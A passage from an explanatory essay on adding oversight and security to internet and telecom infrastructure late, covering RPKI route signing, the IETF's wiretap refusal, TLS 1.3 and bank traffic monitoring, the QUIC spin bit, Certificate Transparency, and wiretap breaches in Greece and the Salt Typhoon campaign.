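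Madory and Snijders measured the check's effect with RouteViews, the monitor from 1995. Between the start of 2022 and April 2024, the average number of observation points that received an invalid route fell by 24%, from 82.5 to 62.5. RIPE NCC and Snijders also deliberately announce invalid routes alongside valid ones for comparison, and the invalid ones spread less far.

On 16 June 2026, a block on the messaging app Telegram in India nearly led to a repeat of the YouTube incident. The government ordered the block because of exam fraud, and the carrier Rcom falsely announced Telegram's addresses in an announcement that leaked abroad. Madory (2026) found in *When Local Blocks Go Global* that the first false route reached only 1.6% of the sources he monitored, probably because Telegram had signed for its addresses and most international carriers rejected Rcom's claim.

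The check explains only part of why Telegram lost so much less of the internet than YouTube, which lost two thirds. Pakistan Telecom announced a smaller block of addresses than YouTube did, so every network that received its route preferred it. Rcom's block was the same size as Telegram's, so many networks would have kept the real route even without the check. Madory adds that the leak would have stayed inside India if Rcom's only international carrier and two other Indian networks had rejected it.

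Signing can spread quickly when one organisation does it for many networks, as happened in China. Between April and July 2026, the national registry, CNNIC, published statements for the country's main providers, and the signed share of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81%. According to Kentik, a single signed file grew from 69 entries to 19,975. A registry can sign on behalf of networks, but it cannot make them reject invalid routes. Each network still has to configure rejection on its own routers, and the new statements protect Chinese addresses only where other networks check them.

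US regulators acted late. In June 2024, the FCC (2024) proposed that broadband providers write confidential plans for securing their routing, and that the nine largest file theirs and publish quarterly data on their progress. More than half of IPv4 routes already had valid statements by then, so the proposal can't explain that milestone, although the prospect of rules may have encouraged some companies. The proposal's legal basis was also weak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024) notes that the FCC relied mainly on its recent ruling that broadband is a telecommunications service. A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in January 2025.

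### What checking the source misses

Some false or harmful routes name the right source. In November 2012, the Indonesian provider Moratel mistakenly offered PCCW its own route to Google. PCCW preferred that route because Moratel was a paying customer, and the extra traffic overwhelmed Moratel's network and cut some users off from Google. The route would have passed RPKI's basic check because it did end at Google. An attacker can also pass the check by inventing a short path that ends at the right network.

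A newer kind of record addresses part of this problem without requiring everyone to sign every message. Each network signs a list of the carriers it uses. If Google had published such a list without Moratel on it, PCCW could have seen that Moratel should not have been passing on the route.

Few networks have these records, called Autonomous System Provider Authorizations, yet. The number of networks with one rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, and the records covered about 0.5% of networks at the start of 2026, according to figures by Job Snijders published by APNIC (2026). Ipregistry put coverage at 2.5% by late July 2026. Members of the Asia-Pacific registry could not publish the records through its portal until that month, when APNIC (2026) announced support. The specification, *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization* by Snijders, Azimov and colleagues (2026), was still a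 draft on 29 July.

### Was waiting reasonable?

The internet became indispensable without any of these checks, and its operators were arguably right not to hurry. The incidents of 1997 and 2008 were brief, and waiting produced a better design. S-BGP would have made routers sign and verify messages themselves, which could have required new hardware, while RPKI moved the cryptography to ordinary computers and dealt with the most common mistakes. RPKI has also put little strain on routing. In *Do RPKI Updates Affect the Internet's Stability?*, Quinzi attributes less than 1% of BGP messages to changes in RPKI records, even after a decade in which RPKI grew a thousandfold.

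This defence is fairly convincing for the years up to about 2012, and perhaps until the software became reliable later that decade. It is weaker for the years after that, when many network operators were waiting for each other rather than for a better design.

The judgment that routing "worked well enough" is also based mainly on the failures that people noticed. Someone who diverts traffic, copies it and sends it on to the right place causes no outage. In 2010, some of the traffic that China Telecom attracted reached its destination after passing through the company's network, and Goldberg found no evidence that this was deliberate. In 2013, researchers reported more targeted diversions through Iceland and Belarus. Collectors can record the false routes but not what anyone did with the traffic, so nobody can say how much harm the missing check allowed.

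Much of the work and risk would also have existed if routing had been secured earlier. Somebody has to keep accurate records of who holds which addresses, and errors in them will always cut people off. APNIC Labs' *Why is Securing BGP just so Damn Hard?* suggests that the problem is inherently very hard and may not have a complete solution, in which case starting earlier would have helped only to a limited extent.

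Starting late did reduce coverage, however. If registries had issued a signed statement with every address block from the beginning, routers could have rejected any announcement without one. Rejecting unsigned announcements in 2026 would have cut off about a third of IPv4 blocks, so networks have to accept them, and a hijacker can still take over addresses whose holders never signed.

IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, provides a rough test of how much a system's age matters. It was ready around 1998, but Gill and colleagues saw only the beginnings of large-scale use in 2011, when RPKI was also arriving. Many networks could therefore have signed for their IPv6 addresses as soon as they started using them.

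| Measure | Source | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, 2019 | LACNIC | 14.4% | 20.2% |
| Valid routes, February 2026 | APNIC | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| Blocks with a signed statement, July 2026 | Ipregistry | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Unsigned blocks that need little work, 2025 | Gouda and colleagues | 47% | 71% |

The sources count routes differently, so the figures are comparable across each row but not down the columns. The last row suggests that older addresses are harder to sign for, as expected of a retrofit. But the newer addresses are only slightly ahead, and most of the unsigned ones would need little work. The five landline companies in the wiretap audit reported that all their newer switches complied, as the law required. No one required networks to sign for their new addresses, and more than a quarter of the IPv6 blocks still have no statement.

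## What happened when monitoring was raised during or after the design of internet protocols?

The people who write a new internet protocol can decide how much its users will reveal to outsiders. Much of this work happens in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body open to anyone. It decides by rough consensus, and companies are free to ignore its decisions. The IETF refused a request for monitoring early in the design of one protocol and a second request late in the design of another. It accepted a small optional signal in a third protocol. After a break-in, Google engineers proposed a public record of website certificates, and browser makers then forced everyone else to use it.

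### The refusal to plan for wiretaps

In the late 1990s, an IETF group was designing a way for the separate parts of a telephone exchange to communicate. Some participants asked about wiretapping features, which makers of telephone equipment often added because the law required them. The IETF had never added such features, so its leaders asked the whole organization whether it should. ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, a list of documents from the debate, dates their message to 11 October 1999. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Many opposed the features and very few strongly supported them, but a sizable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

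The IETF (2000) published its refusal the following May as RFC 2804, one of the numbered documents in which it issues standards and policies. Its first reason was that wiretap laws differ between countries, but its protocols carry traffic between them. If a call from Brazil to Norway passes through the United States, the protocol's designers can't know which country's court orders it should support.

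The second reason was security. A secret tap needs a function that discloses a conversation without alerting the people in it. In an encrypted conference call, for example, the system must hide from participants who else has received the key. Such a system can't guarantee privacy even when nobody is tapping it, and the added complexity makes accidental flaws more likely.

The IETF also doubted that wiretapping features would be much use. Police could already copy unencrypted traffic with ordinary diagnostic tools, and the IETF saw no way to make a tap work if users encrypted their own messages properly. It took no position on whether wiretapping is right, because its members disagreed.

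Some participants objected that somebody would build the features anyway, so the engineers who knew the technology best should do it. The steering group had already asked, in the message that opened the debate (*The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*), whether the IETF could make the features more secure and ensure a reliable audit trail, and whether leaving them to others would weaken the IETF's control over its own standards.

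The objectors were right that somebody would build interception mechanisms. In October 2004, the equipment maker Cisco published its own design for intercepting internet traffic. Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, says he co-wrote it with two others. He had chaired the IETF when it refused. Publishing the design was consistent with RFC 2804, which had asked for any such mechanisms to be described openly so that others could find their weaknesses. The IETF published Cisco's design for information only, with a note referring readers to RFC 2804.

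According to Cisco's document, many countries share some requirements, which weakens the argument based on differing laws. The security argument is stronger because it applies even if every country has the same requirements. But the refusal helped leave broadband carriers without a settled standard when the US wiretap law was extended to them in 2005.

The request came while engineers were still designing the protocol, so lateness can't explain this outcome. The police who wanted the monitoring capability had no power over the people they needed to persuade.

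### What TLS 1.3 took away from the banks

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the encryption that protects most web pages, and companies also use it between computers in their own data centres. In RSA key transport, an older way of starting a TLS connection, the client picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Only the server's private key can decrypt that secret, and the server may use the same private key for years. A bank could therefore give a copy of that key to a monitoring device, which could read recorded traffic without interfering with either computer. A thief who stole the key could also read any old traffic recorded from connections that used it.

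Version 1.3 allows only methods based on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In a small example, both sides agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks a secret number, 3, and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The server picks 7 and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The client then divides 17³ by 23, the server divides 10⁷ by 23, and both get the remainder 14, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 17. Working back to the secrets is easy with such small numbers but infeasible with the huge ones real systems use.

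Both sides normally choose new secrets for each connection and then discard them. This provides forward secrecy, which means that someone who later steals the server's long-term key can't read old recordings, but it also prevents the bank's monitoring device from reading them.

The IETF group designing TLS 1.3 decided early to drop RSA key transport. Salowey was already checking that members agreed in April 2014, in *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3*. Threatpost's *TLS 1.3 Working Group Has Consensus to Deprecate RSA Key Transport* links the decision to fears of spying by criminals and intelligence agencies.

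The banks objected on 22 September 2016, nearly two and a half years later. Andrew Kennedy, writing for BITS, a trade group for about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the working group to postpone its final review until it had found a workable alternative. Banks decrypted their own traffic to detect fraud and malware and to trace faults through many layers of equipment. They also had to keep the communications of certain employees, such as brokers. Kennedy later added that a bank could fire an employee who evaded the controls but would still be liable for the missing record.

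Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer in the group, replied "no", because the aim was a more secure internet. He added that Kennedy's request was "a bit late to the party". The standard was on its fifteenth draft, and the method the banks wanted had disappeared about a dozen drafts earlier.

The delay made the request easy to refuse but probably did not determine the outcome. The group had removed the old method because one key could unlock past traffic, the feature the banks wanted to keep. Another participant agreed that the request was late but thought it would not change the consensus anyway. If the banks had asked earlier, they might still have lost, but they would have had more time to adapt their systems.

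The idea remained under discussion for another eighteen months. In July 2017, an IETF meeting split evenly on whether to work on monitoring inside data centres, according to Russ Housley. That October, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) proposed a compromise that would let a third party read a connection only if both the client and the server agreed.

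At a meeting the following March, participants objected that the client could not tell who would receive the key and that a government might force operators to hand keys over, according to minutes published by the IETF (2018). One participant asked what the point was if browsers did not want to support the feature. Another suggested limiting it to servers within a data centre, but the proposal's supporters refused because some intended clients, such as shop payment terminals, were outside it. The meeting ended with no consensus to adopt the proposal.

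### A rival standard and three workarounds

The banks' supporters had also turned to ETSI, a European standards body. In October 2018, ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 called eTLS, in which the server keeps using the same Diffie-Hellman secret. In the example above, the server would keep using 7 and give a copy to the monitoring device. The device would see the client's 10 on the network and calculate 10⁷ to get the shared key, 14.

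ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) argued that a variant of TLS 1.3 that allows monitoring was necessary where one organisation controls both ends of a connection, and that the server's certificate would tell users about the monitoring. It warned that companies might otherwise block TLS 1.3 and force people back to older, less secure versions. The digital rights group EFF replied that public websites might adopt the weaker variant, deliberately or by accident, and expose billions of people's data. It said a company that controls its servers can log what it needs there and leave out passwords and other details it should never keep.

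The IETF also objected to the use of the TLS name, and ETSI renamed the protocol ETS. In February 2019, the protocol was added to a public catalogue of security flaws because it lacked forward secrecy. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) rates the flaw as medium, at 5.9 out of 10. ETSI had created the standard in order to remove forward secrecy.

The US agency NIST took longer but left TLS 1.3 unchanged. It met with industry in 2018, published a draft guide in January 2024 and issued the final version (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025) nine years after the banks' request. The authors include employees of JPMorgan Chase and US Bank. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes three ways to restore monitoring.

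One approach resembles ETSI's method, except that a central system frequently gives the server a new Diffie-Hellman key pair. If the company changes the pair every day, a stolen private key exposes one day's traffic instead of several years' worth. Forward secrecy is delayed until the company has deleted every copy of the private key, after which the old traffic is safe.

Another method leaves the key exchange unchanged. Software on the server copies each connection's key as the server creates it and sends it to the monitoring system with a number that identifies the connection. A bank that already stores its traffic can probably store the keys too, although NIST warns that their volume can become very large. If a server handles 10,000 connections a second and each key record takes 100 bytes, the keys fill about 86 gigabytes a day. If each connection carries 100 kilobytes, the traffic takes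 up a thousand times as much space.

The third method puts a machine between the client and the server that decrypts the traffic, copies it to the monitoring system and encrypts it again. Neither the client nor the server needs new software, but every connection depends on that machine.

In the message, Kennedy had already named the second and third methods, but called the second hard to scale and the third slow and risky. People therefore spent more of the nine years arguing about solutions and building versions that companies could copy than inventing them. Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, say that giving up inspection of network traffic would be "prohibitively disruptive and expensive" for many organisations. They give no figures, and several of the companies that helped with the project sell inspection equipment.

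NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* restricts the techniques to traffic inside an organisation, but it has not ended the disagreement. When the draft came out, Preuß Mattsson argued that any monitoring should happen on the computers at each end of the connection, with authentication and as little data as possible.

Staying with TLS 1.2 is also becoming harder. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026), a draft standard, would formally discourage RSA key transport in that version too. According to NIST's *Now Available*, companies need TLS 1.3 for encryption that can resist quantum computers.

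The banks' old monitoring relied on a weakness in TLS that others could exploit too, not on a feature of the protocol, and the banks built a legal and technical routine around it. Some of the money they have spent since went to replacing a monitor that was never safe, an expense they would have faced whenever they replaced it. Their delay left them less time to prepare and allowed products designed around the old method to become more entrenched.

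### The spin bit

The IETF published QUIC, a protocol for carrying web traffic, as a standard in 2021. The older protocol, TCP, leaves much of its bookkeeping unencrypted, so network operators can measure how long data takes to travel to a server and back. This helps them find out whether their network is making a page slow. QUIC encrypts nearly all of this information, so its designers added another way to measure the round trip, called the spin bit, before the standard was finished.

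The spin bit is a single 0 or 1 that stays readable in most packets. The client starts by sending packets with the bit set to 0. The server copies the bit from the latest packet it received, and the client sends the opposite of the bit it gets back. If data takes 20 milliseconds each way, the client gets its zeros back after 40 milliseconds and switches to 1. It switches back to 0 another 40 milliseconds later. Anyone along the route can measure the round-trip time by timing these changes, without decrypting anything.

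People worried that the delay would reveal a user's location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 40-millisecond round trip means the two ends are at most 4,000 kilometres of cable apart. An observer can already see both internet addresses, which usually indicate location better. The delay reveals more when someone hides behind a relay, because it may be longer than the visible address would suggest.

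*Does It Spin?* (Kunze, Sander and Wehrle, 2023) cites earlier work by Brian Trammell and Mirja Kühlewind as showing that the concern is negligible. Trammell and Kühlewind had helped develop the spin bit, but their argument is plausible for ordinary connections.

The designers dealt with the remaining concern by making the signal optional. Either end of a connection can switch it off, and even computers that use it must disable it on at least one connection in 16. Some traffic therefore always lacks the signal, so network operators can't easily single out users who refuse it.

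Kunze and colleagues measured how many websites used the spin bit. Between April 2022 and May 2023, they sent weekly requests from a German university to more than 200 million domain names, using a client they had adapted to record the bit. About 10% of the domains that supported QUIC showed spin-bit activity, compared with 6.9% of those on lists of popular sites.

The figures by company explain most of the shortfall. These cover connections to .com, .net and .org domains in one week of May 2023:

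| Company | QUIC connections | Share with spin-bit activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 11.48 million | 0% |
| Google | 6.16 million | 0.1% |
| Hostinger | 1.55 million | 51.9% |
| Fastly | 0.33 million | 0% |
| OVH | 0.22 million | 60.4% |

Cloudflare and Google handled more than three quarters of all the connections and had almost no spin-bit activity. Among the many small companies, the share of connections with spin-bit activity was 53.3%. More than 80% of the connections using the bit went to servers running LiteSpeed, so most of the adoption probably came from a choice by LiteSpeed's developers rather than from thousands of companies deciding to help network engineers.

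The measurements were also often inaccurate. Kunze and colleagues compared them with the delays that their own program recorded in about 86 million connections. The spin bit measurement was within 25% of the program's figure in 30.5% of cases and more than three times that figure in 51.7%. An observer can't use the bit to distinguish a slow network from a slow server. If a server takes 100 milliseconds to prepare a page and the round trip takes 40, the observer may measure 140. An earlier design used two more bits to mark reliable measurements, but the final standard left them out.

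Together, the two results suggest that only about 3% of QUIC domains would have given an accurate reading. This may be a slight underestimate, because the researchers requested only front pages and measurements tend to improve on longer connections. But the study could not show whether ordinary browsers send the signal, and the method doesn't work unless they do.

The spin bit took little work to add because it was added early, but few companies used it. A web host that switches it on gains almost nothing, since the benefit goes to whoever runs the network between the host and its users. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the developers of QUIC software had more urgent work.

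### Public logs for website certificates

A browser checks a website's identity using its certificate, a file in which a trusted company vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to, say, google.com. Browsers trust many such companies, and any of them can vouch for almost any site. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and created more than 500 false certificates.

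Anyone who held the false certificate for Google and controlled a person's internet connection could pose as Google and read that person's e-mail. The certificate dated from 10 July, but nobody raised the alarm until late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome detected the false certificate because it happened to contain a list of the keys that Google really used. Investigators later found about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, from which browsers had checked the certificate. DigiNotar, the company whose systems had issued it, went bankrupt in September.

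That November, the Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed that every certificate should appear in a public log. The IETF published the design, Certificate Transparency, in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the company sends its contents to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
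3. The website shows the browser its certificate and the receipts, and the browser refuses to connect if there are too few from logs it trusts.
4. The owners of websites search the logs for certificates in their names that they did not order.

An intruder at a company like DigiNotar then has to log a false certificate for browsers to accept it, and Google can find the logged certificate within about a day.

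A log's operators could try to delete an embarrassing entry, so the design makes tampering detectable. The log's software computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. Changing any old entry changes the final fingerprint, which outsiders keep and compare. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so someone can check that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries using only about 30 fingerprints.

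Public logs expose unauthorised certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian company Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 because its own alerts had not worked for that address. The logs also publish the names of servers that some companies would rather keep private.

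### How browser makers forced adoption

From 2015, Chrome required receipts for the most expensive class of certificate, which displayed the company's name beside the web address. That year the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had issued test certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. In October 2016, Google announced the same rule for all issuers. It postponed the deadline once, to 30 April 2018, and Apple followed in October 2018. Firefox began requiring logging on desktop computers in February 2025.

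Millions of websites had to comply, but most of their owners didn't have to do anything, because the organisations that issue certificates can put the receipts inside them. Most of the work therefore fell on perhaps a hundred issuers, and the deadline mattered to them. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer that already logged its certificates, began including the receipts in March 2018, a month before the deadline.

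Google also didn't have to convert old certificates, because they expire. None issued before the deadline could last much longer than three years, so the exempt ones had all expired by mid-2021. By contrast, telephone companies could keep an unconverted switch for decades. Since March 2026, new certificates have been valid for at most 200 days, so a new requirement could now reach every public website in about seven months.

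Nearly all publicly trusted certificates are now covered, because websites without the receipts do not work in the main browsers. Companies that issue certificates only for their own internal networks are exempt.

Logging is probably the closest of these cases to an easy and complete retrofit, but it followed a disaster. Adding it in the 1990s would still have required logs, receipts and changes to browsers, and the logs would have needed rebuilding as the web grew. The main consequence of the delay was the harm to people in Iran, who could not have known that their e-mail was exposed. The whole process took nearly seven years, from the break-in to Chrome's general deadline, though only 18 months of that came after Google announced the rule.

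### Why some retrofits were quicker

A control point made logging possible, but Google had much the same power over the spin bit because it makes the most widely used browser and runs many of the servers. If Google and Cloudflare had switched the bit on in May 2023, the share of connections using it in the table's sample could have risen from about 11% to more than 80%, even if one connection in 16 did not use it.

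Google had a much stronger reason to act on certificates than on delay measurement. The intruder had impersonated Google and harmed its users, whereas accurate delay measurements mainly help other companies. Signed internet routes spread slowly for a similar reason, since a network that rejects false routes often protects someone else.

Whoever holds a control point can also use it to stop monitoring. The TLS compromise had little chance on the open internet without the browser makers' support. The banks didn't control the browsers, but they did control their own servers, where they can use NIST's workarounds without anyone else's permission. They might have moved faster if they had taken responsibility for the problem in 2014, when the IETF group decided to drop the old method.

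Logging was also quick to introduce because it required few organisations to change and reused a file that websites already sent to browsers. The SEC's MIDAS system similarly collected feeds that stock exchanges already sold. If Google had needed every website owner to install a new program, the same deadline would have cut off far more websites, and Google might not have dared to enforce it.

The early work on the spin bit may still prove useful because the standard already reserves a place for it in the packet. A company can start using it with a software update, without another round of negotiation at the IETF. The standard does not reserve a place for the two bits that mark reliable measurements.

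## What harm can oversight do when it is installed early?

Early oversight has its own dangers. Intruders can take over a monitor built for the police. A design may suit only the technology of its day, and officials may find new uses for the data a monitor collects.

### The Greek wiretaps

In early 2003, Vodafone Greece upgraded the switches in its mobile network. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reports that the new software, made by Ericsson, included code for copying a customer's calls to the police. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for entering court orders and keeping a list of them. A Greek decree on how to carry out lawful interception took effect only in March 2005. For about two years, the network could tap phones without the rules or records that should accompany that power.

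In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed software that used this code. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The switches sent a copy of each call to other mobile phones, where the intruders could listen. Nobody noticed until January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. That set off an automatic error report, and Ericsson's engineers found the hidden program while investigating it.

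With a complete interception system, an auditor can compare the taps a switch is running with the court orders that staff have entered, and a tap without an order is a good sign that something is wrong. Vodafone couldn't make that comparison, though it might not have caught these intruders, because they also kept their taps off the switch's own list. The company stored the relevant logs for only five days because it needed the space for billing data, so any trace of the original installation had disappeared more than five months before anyone looked. Vodafone lost more evidence during the investigation by upgrading two servers without keeping backups and by destroying visitor books on schedule. A Greek regulator fined it €76 million, but by 2007 nobody had identified the intruders.

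The case is fairly clear evidence that early installation can do harm. Vodafone ordered the full interception system on 31 October 2005 and received it 18 days later. If Ericsson had supplied the copying code only then, the intruders of 2004 would have had to write that part themselves or find another way to listen. They might have managed, since their own program ran to about 6,500 lines. But Vodafone gained nothing from having the code early, and waiting for it would apparently have taken less than three weeks.

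### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese state-backed hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) relayed reports that the hackers got in by exploiting the systems that carriers maintain for lawful wiretaps. If that were the full explanation, the 1994 wiretap law would have made possible the worst breach in American telecommunications history.

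Officials later gave a more qualified account. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official as saying that the hackers reached the wiretap systems but did not necessarily enter through them. At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) notes that the government had not disclosed the methods used or the specific systems targeted.

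The evidence that the hackers targeted the interception systems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they got in through them. Without the 1994 law, the hackers could still have stolen call records, but there would have been much less of a list of people under surveillance for them to find at a carrier. Some of the court orders concern suspected foreign agents, so a spy service that read them might learn which of its people the United States was watching.

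Missing records made this case worse too. Many of the breached systems lacked proper logging, according to Nextgov. In December 2024, a CISA official could not say for certain that the hackers were gone, because investigators still didn't know the full extent of the hackers' activity. By then the campaign had reached around 80 providers in the United States and abroad.

Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reveals that CISA commissioned a June 2022 report that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecommunications networks, then withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the hacks, but this is uncertain. One weakness the report identified was an old signalling protocol. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers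 did not use it to gain access, although one said it had helped their early reconnaissance. Broader standards might still have closed the routes they did use.

The police end of a wiretap is also vulnerable. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network holds surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The intruders exploited the infrastructure of a vendor, a commercial internet provider. The government's notice to Congress did not identify the intruders or the data they might have taken.

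### The case against built-in access

Security researchers had warned of such intrusions for years. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) oppose laws that would guarantee police access to all data and communications. They argue that such access forces engineers to keep keys they would otherwise discard, which undoes forward secrecy. It also makes systems more complex, so engineers miss more flaws, and it creates a few places where one break-in exposes many people.

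*A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) summarises what Blaze and Bellovin concluded from the Greek case. Blaze took it as evidence that interception functions built into a network become attractive targets, which is a reason to leave them out. Bellovin agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedure, which also suggests how to make such functions less dangerous.

A few serious intrusions show that the danger is real but not how common it is. Many countries require telephone companies to support wiretaps, but there is no reliable count of how many of those systems have run for years without abuse. Any count would miss undetected abuse, and the Greek intruders might never have been discovered if they hadn't made a mistake. The intrusions also have to be weighed against the crimes that lawful taps helped solve.

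Most of this evidence concerns access held by the state, or a function built to provide it, so it applies less to records that the parties to a transaction keep for themselves. Someone who takes over an interception function can choose whom to listen to next, which stealing a shop's record of past sales doesn't allow. The theft of ordinary records can still do harm, though. Salt Typhoon also stole call records that carriers keep for their own business.

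### Rules written for older technology

Suppose a city had required taxi firms in 1990 to keep tapes of their radio dispatchers for a month so that police could trace a passenger's journey. A firm that now takes all its bookings through an app has no tapes, so it could obey the rule by keeping nothing, while an older firm that still uses radio would have to keep paying for storage. The rule would no longer cover most journeys, even if every firm obeyed it.

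Something similar happened to a safeguard in the 1994 wiretap law. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that any interception within their "switching premises" has legal authority and that one of their employees takes part. Putting the protection there made sense when someone who wanted to misuse a tap generally had to reach the exchange. Thirty years later, an intruder could start with an office computer or a supplier's account and work through the network to the switch.

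On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC tried to update the safeguard by ruling that section 105 obliges carriers to protect their networks against all unlawful interception. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Officials in the outgoing administration told reporters that such measures would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese", according to The Record.

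The FCC, under new leadership, rescinded the ruling on 20 November 2025. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), it reasoned that Section 105 covers only the switching premises, and that the courts understand interception as capturing messages in transit, which excludes stored data. It also concluded that it can enforce the law only through formal rules, and it had adopted none on this point. The FCC considered the ruling too vague for carriers to know which weaknesses to fix first, and said voluntary cooperation was working better. Carriers reported that they were installing security fixes faster, tightening access and setting up ways to review their logs.

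In GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate*, Commissioner Anna Gomez disagrees, arguing that the law does give the FCC authority over carriers' security and that voluntary cooperation is not enough against state-backed hackers. The FCC's reading is plausible, but it means the safeguard protects only the room that houses the switch, while intruders come in from elsewhere. Under the same reading, section 105 would apparently not cover the theft of old call records. Congress could have avoided this in 1994 by describing the result it wanted instead of a place.

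Regulators of US futures markets have argued over the same choice. In December 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation AT, a set of controls on automated trading. It would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges each to run specified checks on orders. Some firms would also have had to register with the CFTC, keep the source code of their trading programs and hand it over on request without a subpoena. After receiving 73 letters, most of them critical, the CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 to require two levels of checks instead of three. In mid-2020, it voted three to two to withdraw the proposal.

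Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, objects in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) that the withdrawn proposal would have "frozen in time" a list of controls drawn up in 2015. He notes that futures trading had grown by more than half since then. Commissioner Rostin Behnam replies that the proposal was flexible, and that some critics found it too flexible. In autumn 2019, the data generated by trading in one popular contract rose tenfold, and Behnam thinks required limits on messages could have prevented this. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and disconnecting repeat offenders, which suggests that it could update its own controls faster than the CFTC could.

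Regulation AT is weak evidence about early installation, however. It never took effect, and about 96% of futures trading was already electronic by the time the CFTC withdrew it. Tarbert shows that the market changed but does not name a control on the list that had stopped being useful. The dispute over source code is more informative. Firms objected to both preserving and surrendering the code, but what the CFTC specifically ruled out was compelling them to surrender it without a subpoena. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT Hello Electronic Trading Principles* notes that the three general principles proposed to replace Regulation AT also omitted the requirements to test and monitor trading programs.

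The Clipper chip is a better example of how installing oversight early could have locked in a flawed design. Abelson and colleagues recall that the US government proposed the chip in 1993 because it expected encryption to become widespread, and eventually abandoned it. The chip would have encrypted telephone calls while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994, Blaze found that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls. If manufacturers had already put the chip in millions of phones, the police would have had an unreliable way to monitor calls, and everyone else would have faced the risks of built-in access until the phones were replaced.

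### New uses and fixed costs

People who collect information for one purpose often find another use for it. In 2020, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other. Ministers said the data would be used only to trace people exposed to COVID-19. In January 2021, the government told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes. Investigating a murder is a reasonable purpose, but people had agreed to carry the app for contact tracing only.

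Both companies and governments do this. Telephone companies already analysed their call data to spot customer trends, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest letting security staff use the same tools, because a statistical search might have linked calls on the tapped Greek phones with calls to the phones that received the copies. A new use like this can be worthwhile, but a rule against all new uses would have forbidden it.

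Early mandates may also favour large firms. The internet telephone company that expected to pay at least $268,000 for its first year of wiretap compliance would have spent about $54 per customer with 5,000 customers, or about 5 cents with 5 million. The effect is probably worst in a young industry, where most firms are small and some will decide not to enter.

The FCC used a version of this argument in November 2025, when it complained that the January ruling imposed the same requirements on every carrier whatever its size or risk. But the trade associations that asked it to rescind the ruling represent the largest carriers along with smaller ones. If the ruling gave the largest carriers an advantage over small rivals, they evidently didn't think it was worth the cost. A regulator can exempt small firms at the start and lower the threshold later. If it starts by covering every firm, some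 of those that needed an exemption may have closed by the time it grants one.

### Safeguards on the monitor

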